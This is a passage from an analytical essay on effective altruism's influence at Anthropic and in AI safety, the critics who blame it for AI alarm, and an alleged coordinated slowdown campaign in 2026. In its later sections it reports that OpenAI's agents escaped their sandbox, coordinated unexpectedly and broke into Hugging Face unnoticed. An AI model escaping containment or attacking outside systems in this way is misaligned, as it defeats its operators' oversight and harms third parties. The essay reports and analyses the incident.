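Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, also guessed that "dozens, if not hundreds" of Anthropic's less prominent employees had signed the pledge. The Journal's later count supports the lower end of that guess.

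The largest count is of people in Anthropic's equity donation programme. About half of the company's staff take part, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. At September's headcount that would be about 2,650 people, more than fifty times the number of known signatories. Taking part doesn't show that someone is an effective altruist, because the programme also gives employees who want to support a local hospital or a church a strong reason to join. Anthropic adds three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every one that a newer employee pledges. Canelakes quotes an estimate that employees have pledged $23 billion in stock and that the company will add $53 billion. If both figures are right, about two-thirds of the pledged stock came from people who qualify for the higher rate.

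Which charities the employees choose would be better evidence of a tie to effective altruism than how much they give. Takvim reports that employees have been meeting charities at the company's San Francisco offices, and that animal welfare is one of the causes they favour. Effective altruists give animal welfare a prominence that few other groups of rich donors do. But this evidence may take years to appear, because most employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until 2027, and a donor can leave shares in a charitable account for years before choosing a charity.

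These counts do not support Torres's description if it refers to the workforce. A small minority of Anthropic's employees have a documented commitment to EA, though that minority seems to be larger than at any of its main rivals.

### How a small share can matter

Effective altruists are probably more common on safety teams than in the companies as a whole. AFP reports that the movement has influenced staff at OpenAI and elsewhere, "particularly those working on AI safety", but gives no numbers. No published count covers safety teams separately from the rest of their companies.

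Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and a critic publishes the names of 100 who have ties to EA, or 2% of the staff. If they were spread evenly, a safety team of 120 would have two or three of them. But if 70 of them work in that team, they make up 58% of it, while the other 30 are only 0.6% of the remaining 4,880 employees. "Two per cent of the company" and "most of the safety team" would then both be accurate. Someone who had met only the safety team, and assumed that everyone else was like them, would estimate that the company employed about 2,900 people with ties to EA.

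Such a team's influence depends on what it decides. If managers need its approval to release a model, 70 people there matter more than 700 in sales, but they may matter very little if they only write a report that the chief executive can ignore. The history of the Amodei faction suggests that people with strong views about safety could lose most of the arguments at OpenAI for years.

Some of the known signatories at Anthropic hold important positions. Amanda Askell wrote the principles for how Claude, the company's AI model, should behave. Avital Balwit is Dario Amodei's chief of staff, and Evan Hubinger is a safety researcher. Newspapers tend to name prominent people, so the other signatories may be less senior. Three of the seven founders have also signed, a far higher proportion than among the staff. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* points out that any four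 founders can decide how to cast the founders' 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

An employee can also become influential by leaving. Jacob Coxon, another signatory, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned in a post on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had about 170 million views within weeks. Nobody could have predicted that reach from a headcount, and it had little to do with his seniority.

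### A scale of ties

The counts above use different tests of membership, and critics who publish lists of names use even looser ones. It helps to rank the ties by how strongly each suggests that a person is or was a member.

| Tie | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calls themselves an effective altruist or rationalist | Membership at the time | Whether they would still say so |
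| Signed the Giving What We Can pledge | A costly commitment to EA's approach to charity | Which causes they care about |
| Worked for an EA organisation | Long contact and probably some agreement | Whether they shared its aims or needed a job |
| Received a grant from an EA funder | The funder liked the project | What the recipient believes |
| Has an account on the EA Forum or LessWrong | Interest in the discussion | Whether they came to agree or to argue |
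| Is a friend, housemate or spouse of a member | Acquaintance | Almost everything about their own views |

Even the evidence in the top row should be dated. Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, published a post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", which is conclusive only for 2019. Some members also resist treating EA as an identity. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit, told AFP that it is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". On that view, someone could share the values for years without ever calling themselves an effective altruist.

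Several ties may amount to only one piece of evidence. A person who spends five years at an EA grant-maker will almost certainly make friends there and may well open a forum account. A list would show three ties, but the friendships and the account add little to what the job already shows.

The scale ranks ties by membership, which may not match their influence. A spouse may affect someone's thinking more than a pledge signed fifteen years ago. Friendships can also create conflicts of interest, even between people with quite different opinions. According to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the non-profits that might review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a reviewer with friends there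 could meet that rule and still find it awkward to publish a harsh report.

Askell has one strong tie, her early signing of the pledge, and one weak one, her former marriage to William MacAskill. The marriage adds little because the pledge already shows that she took up the movement's ideas very early. Her remark that EA was "not a theme of the organization" described Anthropic rather than herself. The remark is consistent with the Journal's count as a statement about thousands of employees, but it is less helpful as a description of the people, including Askell, who founded the company and shaped its model.

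Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher with an Oxford doctorate, worked at Open Philanthropy from the beginning of 2019 until the end of October 2025, and led the team that examined the beliefs behind its spending on AI. Two weeks later he joined Anthropic to work on Claude's values. His EA Forum account has 3,767 points of "karma", which readers award for posts and comments they like. These ties would justify placing him high on a list of connected staff, but he has also published his opinions at length, and they are a better guide to his views than his ties are.

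### Carlsmith on joining an AI company

When he changed jobs, Carlsmith published an essay on whether people who worry about AI should work for the companies that build it. He showed it to the communications staff of both employers beforehand but said he spoke only for himself. He thinks AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He also thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing such a catastrophe or playing an important part in it.

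Carlsmith joined mainly to help write the document that sets out the character and values Claude should have. He also wanted to see at first hand an industry he had written about from a distance. He acknowledges an objection to work on the document, which is that better instructions will not prevent the greatest danger if it comes from AI systems that disobey them. He gives this some weight, but he thinks a system could also cause a disaster by doing exactly what its makers asked, much as King Midas was harmed by getting his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold.

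A more basic objection is that Anthropic makes the world more dangerous by adding to the race between AI companies. Carlsmith tentatively thinks the good it can do outweighs this, and he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits he is less sure than he would like to be, but he doesn't think the decision to work there depends on this question, because a safety researcher can do good even inside a company that does harm overall.

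Some people who worry about AI think the priority should be to stop or slow its development, and that this is easier to pursue from outside the AI companies. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but he thinks someone should be doing safety research now, because a pause is useful largely for the time it gives researchers to make AI safe. He adds that a company can promote restraint by publishing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

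Carlsmith has less of an answer to the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. If most AI safety experts work in one place, they may start to think alike and hesitate to criticise their employer, and fewer will be available to governments and non-profits. He says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on this concern.

The remaining objections concern how the job might affect Carlsmith. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, although he negotiated the freedom to write about everything else. He might absorb his colleagues' opinions, or readers might take his presence as an endorsement of the company. His shares might make him reluctant to do anything that would hurt its business. He promised to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value. One reader of his essay on LessWrong asked why he would accept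 shares at all, since his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. That seems a fair question, because someone who can afford to lose a fortune may still prefer to keep it.

Carlsmith believes that in a wiser and better coordinated world no company would be allowed to try to build superintelligence yet, and that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own. He wrote that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, and might have pushed harder for regulation. He had not yet started work there, but if his impression is accurate, a critic who assumed that everyone at Anthropic thinks like the former Open Philanthropy staff would be wrong about most of the company.

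### Why network maps overstate membership

Some critics map these ties. In September 2026 DataRepublican, a right-wing commentator in Utah who posts under that name, announced that she would release a map of the EA network the next day and called it her biggest project yet. She was reacting to the response to Coxon's resignation. By her account, right-wing posters on X suspected an organised campaign, began to trace the funding of non-profits such as METR, and kept finding effective altruists among the leading voices for a slowdown.

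In her announcement, she described the typical effective altruist as scientifically minded, often neurodivergent, and inclined to leave religion out of their calculations, though she acknowledged that some are religious. Many engineers who have never heard of EA would fit that description. Readers can't use a map as a count of members unless they know exactly what criteria were used to include people.

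DataRepublican's previous project mapped American socialists. Alberty (2026), in *Utah's "DataRepublican" launches socialist tracker*, shows the map as densely packed profile pictures joined by lines in many colours, with a key to ideologies. Critics called the project a tool for spying on citizens, while DataRepublican called it a personal project.

A map of this sort can be accurate in every line and still make members seem far more numerous than they are. Suppose that 100 of a company's 5,000 employees are effective altruists, and that each has a documented link, such as a jointly written paper, to 20 colleagues who are not. If no two members share a contact, a map of members and their contacts would show 2,100 people, or 42% of the company, but fewer than one in twenty of those people would be members. In practice, many members would share contacts. If that halved the number of contacts,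 the map would show 1,100 people, of whom about one in eleven would be a member.

The starting point also affects what a map shows, as it did in Ahmed's study of AI safety. A map that begins with people who want to slow AI down will miss the effective altruists who build AI enthusiastically or spend their time on malaria. It will also leave out most of each person's other connections. Someone who once spoke at an EA conference may have worked for a bank for ten years and belong to a church, but a map of EA will show only the conference. Unless each link has a date, a job that ended in 2016 will look the same as one that began last month.

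Critics can avoid much of this by publishing their evidence for each link. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* does so for Page Hedley, the former OpenAI adviser, and Steven Adler, who together lead the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards. Hedley has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was recently a director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI safety. Adler once worked for an institute whose founder the Review calls an effective altruist. He also donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic. The evidence is fairly strong for Hedley, but for Adler it shows only whom he worked for and that he supported the same political cause as an AI company. The Review says it traced both men to "core EA organizations", but readers can see from the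 details it printed how different the two cases are.

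## Who blames these communities for AI alarm, and on what grounds

Critics have blamed effective altruists and rationalists for alarm about AI since at least 2022, but they rarely agree about what the two communities did wrong. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, thinks effective altruists helped start a race to build harmful systems. David Sacks thinks they want to slow a race that he believes the United States must win. The critics also attack one another. A writer at Pirate Wires, a technology publication, ranked Gebru above Yudkowsky for influence among "anti-AI" zealots, and credited Yudkowsky with writing more cogently about the risks than almost anyone.

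Evidence for one accusation can therefore weaken another. For example, the early investments in DeepMind and Anthropic support Gebru's case but make it harder to describe the investors as people who want to stop AI.

### Gebru and the charge of distraction

Gebru was co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about biases in language models. According to Time, she says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Her 2022 Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, criticised the movement's influence on AI research and blamed it for a race to develop harmful systems.

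Gebru's version of the origin claim covers the building of AI as well as the fear of it. Her best evidence is the history of the AI companies' founders and first investors. The founders reply that AI was coming anyway.

Other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. The technology writer Molly White argues in *Effective obfuscation* that effective altruists and accelerationists both assume extremely powerful AI will arrive soon. She says that people who believe AI might soon kill everyone, or cure every disease, are easily distracted from biased algorithms, the loss of artists' rights and the hidden human labour behind AI products.

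Whether warnings about extinction take attention or money away from problems such as bias depends on where it would otherwise have gone. Moskovitz's grants for AI safety might well have gone to malaria nets or farm animals instead, so it is not clear that research on bias lost any funding. Legislators' time is different, because a committee that uses its one hearing to discuss extinction cannot use it to discuss algorithms that unfairly reject job applicants. But the danger may be real even if it distracts from other problems, so White's argument is more about priorities than about whether the warnings are true.

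Faine Greenwood, who writes about drones, goes further. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) imagines a country that ignores aviation engineers and barely regulates drones. It spends its money on new graduates and eccentric bloggers who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The comparison implies that fears of superintelligent AI can be dismissed, since nobody needs to prepare for such dogs. It would have worked better a few years earlier, because OpenAI's agents had already broken into the company Hugging Face when Greenwood published it on 25 September 2026. The attack shows that AI systems can cause harm outside the bounds their operators set, though not that AI could end all life. Greenwood is more persuasive about expertise. Aviation has experienced specialists who spend years studying dull and realistic accidents,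 and a field that recruits mainly through online forums and student groups may have too few people like that.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Émile Torres was once a self-described "true believer" in longtermism. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres recalls speaking at the Future of Humanity Institute and publishing dozens of articles defending the worldview. By the end of 2019, Torres had decided that longtermism was bad philosophy and that people could use it to justify extreme actions.

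Torres and Gebru later worked together on a paper about the people trying to build AGI. Gebru's main interest was the movement's connection with eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Torres explains in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that many of the people they discussed belonged to several movements at once. Bostrom, for example, had helped to found longtermism, and his institute had shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Listing every connection for every person became unmanageable, so they invented an acronym, TESCREAL. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, explains the letters:

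- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance to live indefinitely.
- Extropianism: they should settle space and create or become new kinds of mind.
- Singularitarianism: superhuman intelligence will arrive in the medium-term future.
- Cosmism: nearly the same as extropianism.
- Rationalism, Effective altruism and Longtermism.

Gebru and Torres argued in a 2024 paper that the wish to build AGI grew out of twentieth-century eugenics and still carries some of its discriminatory attitudes. They also accused companies of using the language of safety to escape responsibility for the harm their products do.

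The historical part of the argument is well supported. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson did meet among transhumanists, and many of the same people appear in the later movements. Ozy Brennan, who defends effective altruists against Torres, concedes that the label can help a confused outsider see what opponents have in common. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to shape the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars.

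Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to live for ever or settle other planets. Torres also relies heavily on philosophers' thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's argument that it would be better to torture one person than to let an unimaginable number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of all kinds invent such cases, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on them. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has consistently advised against taking harmful jobs.

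Brennan concedes a point that helps Torres's argument. Effective altruists act on philosophical arguments more than most philosophers do, and they talk of "getting off the crazy train" before an argument leads somewhere terrible. But they struggle to say when to get off, and Brennan says they tend to change the subject when asked. Without a clear rule, the movement has to depend on its members' good sense, which failed in Bankman-Fried's case.

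Even if the whole genealogy is right, it does not show whether AI is dangerous. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two founders of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but the correlation coefficient they developed is still valid. Torres, the movement's harshest academic critic, does not claim that the genealogy is a reason to dismiss AI risk. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Sacks's.

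Other critics on the left focus on the movement's change of direction. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* describes a movement that attracted people with the cause of global poverty and then offered them fear of AI. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, in Radical Philosophy, also starts from the shift away from poverty and factory farming. Gleiberman's research suggests that the movement's early leaders were interested in AI from the beginning. Futrelle (2026), in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?* in The Nation, considers the movement's other excesses far worse than its warnings about AI.

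### Andreessen and the cost of delay

Accelerationists object to the fear of AI because they expect AI to do enormous good. Andreessen, an investor in OpenAI, was one of the best-known accelerationists by 2023. According to Brennan's summary, Andreessen believes that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who call for delay have the blood of sick and starving people on their hands.

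His best evidence is technology's effect on child survival. For most of history only half of all children lived to 15, and now 96% do, a figure Brennan uses against Torres's call to halt innovation. If AI speeds up medical research, delaying it could lead to many deaths, and the people who die will never know that a treatment was possible.

A rough calculation shows what Andreessen has to assume. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year and a pause delays it by five years. The pause then costs five million lives. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the pause saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

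5 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.06%,

or about one chance in 1,600. If AI would save ten million lives a year, the threshold rises to about 0.6%. These figures ignore future generations, so rejecting longtermism does not help Andreessen here. He needs to show that the danger is very small, or that a pause would hardly reduce it. The second is more promising, because careless developers might ignore a pause that careful ones observed.

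Another Techdirt article accuses accelerationists of believing that technology follows a fixed path that people can only accept. It compares this belief to the Marxist doctrine that revolution was inevitable, which left no room for debate about the means. Accelerationists can avoid this criticism by arguing that people should choose rapid progress, but then they have to justify that choice given the risks.

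### Sacks and the billion dollars

Sacks made his best-known accusation in November 2025, when he was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, a Fortune article by Roytburg (2025), reports Sacks's argument that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors and non-profits had manufactured public distrust of AI. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology and has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors linked to EA, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. She estimates that they have spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI, and that Open Philanthropy gave by far the most.

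Weiss-Blatt's figure is more than twice the $431 million that the four main funds had given by early 2025. Both could be correct, because she includes Buterin, whose gifts are not part of the four funds' totals, and may use a broader definition of the work. Compact, a political magazine, reports that six grant-makers aligned with EA spent $1.25 billion in 2025 alone, but that sum appears to cover all their causes, including global health.

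A billion dollars is therefore a plausible total for giving, but not for a publicity campaign, because much of the money paid for technical research at universities and non-profits. If, say, a tenth of it had gone to advocacy and journalism over ten years, that would have been $10 million a year. That could still influence a few officials and reporters, but it would be a modest sum for changing opinion in a country of more than 300 million people.

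Sacks argues that the money changed opinions by comparing China with the United States. In the polling he cites, 83% of respondents in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries also differ in their press, government and recent economic growth, any of which could explain the gap. A better test would compare countries that are similar in those respects but received different amounts of money from these donors.

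Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a blog about EA, told Roytburg that most people were worried about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If donors' money had created the public's fears, people ought to have been afraid of extinction. This was a good reply in 2025, but it is weaker now. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The poll does not show where they got the idea. They might have heard it from a charity, but by then the heads of the largest AI companies were also saying it in public.

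Some people in the administration also suspect regulatory capture, in which companies influence rules to protect themselves from competitors. Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The best evidence for this suspicion is Demis Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded standards body. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk told Trump they opposed it, partly because it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their worry is reasonable, though Zuckerberg and Musk run rivals of those three companies.

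### What the accusers stand to gain

Sacks has a financial interest in AI himself. According to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, government ethics rules required his venture firm to sell some but not all of its AI holdings. Its portfolio, worth billions of dollars, includes stakes in Musk's SpaceX and many AI start-ups. Some officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation.

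Sacks gave up his post in March 2026 and became co-chair of a White House advisory council on technology. In May he persuaded Trump to scrap an executive order that would have required a longer government review of AI models, according to people familiar with the matter. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were unhappy with the decision, and Trump later signed a weaker version. This account is better evidence of influence than anything in the public record about a Horizon fellow, because it concerns one identifiable decision. But like Matheny's remark about export controls, it comes from people with their own views about who deserves credit or blame.

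Other opponents of regulation also have money at stake. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down, and Huang has contributed to Trump's new White House ballroom. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife have given $25 million to Trump and organisations affiliated with him, more than half of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. Brockman's donation does not prove that he wanted to prevent regulation, any more than a grant from Open Philanthropy proves that its recipient wanted a slowdown.

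These interests are a reason to check the accusers' claims, but they do not make the claims false. Sacks has long favoured light regulation, so he may have bought shares in AI companies because he was optimistic about them. Amodei's supporters can similarly point out that he held his fears years before he had a company.

The looser tests that critics apply to effective altruists would also tie Sacks to these communities. He was an early executive at PayPal, which Peter Thiel co-founded, and Thiel was an early backer of Yudkowsky's institute. Sacks is therefore connected through Thiel to the founder of LessWrong, but that is not evidence of his opinions, which are the opposite of Yudkowsky's.

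### Sankar's revolutionary vanguard

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the American military. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, a September 2026 essay for The Free Press, Sankar (2026) called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". He compared its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who claimed that their understanding of humanity's future gave them the right to make others obey. Yáñez-Richards of the news agency EFE reports that Sankar added on X that the old vanguard claimed to know history's inevitable course, while the new one claims to know its probable course.

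Sankar makes both the origin claim and the ties claim, and his best evidence is the field's dependence on two fortunes. Almost no voters had a say in how the donors used that money. But donors who want AI regulation have to persuade elected legislators, who can refuse, whereas Lenin's party seized power and banned its opponents. If Sankar's complaint is that rich people have too much influence over AI policy, it applies equally to the executives who called Trump about Hassabis's proposal.

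Claiming that the future is uncertain is also different from claiming to know it. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% thinks it probably won't happen, but wants precautions anyway. Sankar could still object that a probability no one can verify gives a small group too much room to demand whatever it likes.

### The Pentagon and the White House memo

The Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic turned into an official attack on EA during 2026. Read's *What Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon tells us* describes how Trump responded early in the year to Anthropic's limits on military use by ordering every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and calling it a "Radical Left AI company". Ninety minutes later, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Hegseth has also accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric"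 to force the military into submission.

The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* finds Anthropic's principles suspiciously selective, because the company had just loosened its own safety policy in response to competition and had accepted money from the Qatari government's investment fund. That is a fair criticism of its consistency. But Anthropic's stated reasons for its position were that AI was not yet reliable enough to operate weapons alone and that no law governed its use in mass surveillance. A civil libertarian with no connection to EA could give the same reasons.

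The attacks on EA by name intensified in mid-September, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. An X account of the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, then told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. On 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist in front of the Pentagon, with a caption that, according to *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), said the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Semafor's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes these posts as part of that campaign.

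Trump himself dismissed the fear of AI, telling Huang on 14 September that "the whole thing is a hoax" during a live recording of a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. He offered no evidence about where the fear came from or why it was wrong. Nolan and Forlini suggest that he is opposed because the administration does not want to lose ground to China and fears that slower AI development could bring down the stock market.

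The following week a memo about EA began to circulate in the White House. AFP and Peter Singer both describe it as a White House memo, but *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, an Axios report (Curi and Caputo, 2026), says the memo's author is a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House. The memo is therefore weaker evidence of the government's position than the Pentagon's posts. The adviser wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei as one of the builders of its network. A passage on "The Anthropic knot" covers his sister's marriage to Karnofsky.

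Those passages contain the memo's claims about origins and ties, and the evidence for Amodei's early involvement is good. Other parts cover abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, which the memo does not directly connect to Amodei. These parts can make conservative readers dislike the people giving the warnings, but they do not help those readers judge whether the warnings are right. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies see Amodei as an "easy foil" because of his politics and his focus on safety.

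Anthropic has tried to distance itself from EA, and Amodei points to the benefits he expects from AI. Some of the movement's critics are Democrats. One Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous and that their claims about AI safety were "bullshit".

### Strangers, shrimp and families

The memo accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". There is a serious moral objection behind this charge. In Compact's version, a parent loves a daughter's smile more than a stranger's because people live in particular places among particular people, and their duties follow from this. On this view, an ethic that gives every sentient being an equal claim treats that love as a defect.

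Critics on the left make a similar argument. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* imagines a charity that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work. If a mosquito net costs $2 to $5 and every 600 nets save one child, the same money could save three to eight children a week. A strict effective altruist might conclude that helping the former prisoners is wrong. The article presents this kind of calculation as a convenience for the very rich, who can excuse any fortune by pointing to the good they plan to do with it.

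Effective altruists have reason to send money abroad even if they value foreigners and citizens equally, because a dollar goes much further in a poor country. But this does not fully answer Compact's criticism, since many people believe they owe more to their own community even when the money would do more good elsewhere.

Singer (2026) replied to the slogan and the memo on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. He wrote that donors had directed $1.4 billion through GiveWell to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 for each life. He also argued that effective altruists had been right to warn a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted, and cited the recent attacks by AI agents. He spends much of the rest of the reply attacking the administration in return for its cuts to foreign aid. Singer says he is "not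 an AI doomer" and thinks AI can go well.

None of this moral argument settles whether AI is dangerous, and extinction would kill American families too.

### Official policy after the midterms

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, did not fully share Trump's position and often pushed for more government scrutiny of AI. The press attacks continued into November. The New York Post called EA a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller, a conservative website, wrote of "The AI Doomsday Cartel". AFP quotes a response from Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes".

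Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and is therefore a participant in the dispute, writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections. Trump still opposed binding rules on AI and could veto a bill. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat, supporters would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, and in which almost 80% of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules even if that slowed development.

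By early December the argument had moved to what a law should contain. In *AI #197*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Mowshowitz reports that Amodei had published a second essay on pacing AI, listing five things he wanted from legislation. Huang had testified before Congress, where he reportedly answered many questions by saying he did not know or could not remember.

### Too many of the same people

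Some observers are uneasy about how alike the people in AI safety are, without denying that AI could be dangerous. This form of the ties claim concerns the quality of the group's judgement. It gets some support from the 2024 EA Survey, in which 68.8% of respondents were male, 75% were white and the average age was 32.4, as Nolan and Forlini report. In AFP's explainer on effective altruism, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman says that a movement based on data is easier to sell to people who make decisions with data. That would attract engineers more readily than humanities graduates.

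People with the same training can miss the same things. A group of programmers might overestimate how much a very intelligent machine could achieve by thinking, because thinking is most of their own work. A factory manager or a diplomat might point out how often good plans fail because a delivery is late or somebody refuses to cooperate. They might also find dangers that the programmers had overlooked, so greater variety could make the group either less worried or more worried.

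Effective altruists reply that they are less uniform than they appear to outsiders. Shanil Wijesinghe told AFP that members interpret the movement's values differently and should "embrace those differences". Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, even if this means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Members' preferences among causes did vary widely in the survey. This does not resolve the concern about background, because people who disagree about the importance of malaria and shrimp welfare may still have learned about AI from the same few books.

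The men advising Trump against regulation are also a narrow group. Sacks, Zuckerberg and Huang all made their money in technology and have investments that depend on it. Their agreement that fears of AI are exaggerated calls for the same caution as agreement among three friends from LessWrong, because in both cases the three people may not have reached their views independently.

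## The charge of a coordinated campaign in autumn 2026

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown of AI. It said they had exploited an attack by OpenAI's agents, an open letter from staff at the AI companies, and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long wanted to build AGI, had already made a narrower charge about the resignation alone in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). These charges are easier to check than a general complaint about influence because most of the events have a date, and one has a time to the minute.

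### From the attack to Amodei's essay

In July a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment they were working in, coordinated in ways the company had not expected, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it, according to Singal in *Will AI Kill You?* Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to OpenAI's later technical report, and on 21 July the public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and cited the attack. Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act the same day.

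The open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed it at launch. The count passed 1,200 within two days and had reached 1,324 by the beginning of August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the letter. The signatories included Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The Decoder reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

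On 26 August METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the attack. OpenAI published its own report the same day, according to Fortune.

Coxon resigned on 8 September. He was 27 and had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In a thread on X he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he suggested agreements between rival companies to slow down, or a temporary ban on some kinds of progress. The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes before the thread. Within two days he had also been on Fox News, CBS and MSNBC, and 27 members of Congress reposted the thread.

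Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours.

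Four explanations could account for this sequence:

- **Planned publicity:** Coxon arranged in advance for the press to cover his resignation.
- **Ordinary cooperation:** advocates who know one another shared news and promoted one another's work.
- **A single plan:** some group directed the whole sequence, from the letter to the essay.
- **Independent reactions:** a real attack alarmed many people, who responded separately.

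Planned publicity, ordinary cooperation and independent reactions could all have happened together. The Review's charge is true only if there was a single plan, so useful evidence is anything that would be likely with such a plan and unlikely without one.

### How much of the resignation was planned

Coxon certainly planned some of the publicity. An interview can't appear before an announcement unless the reporter knew about it, and Gizmodo confirms that he gave the Journal an exclusive before posting. Companies and politicians often do the same when they want careful coverage. The 18-minute gap is good evidence of planned publicity, but it doesn't help settle the larger charge, because Coxon would have talked to a newspaper first whether he had made up his mind a week earlier or was part of a network that had been plotting since July.

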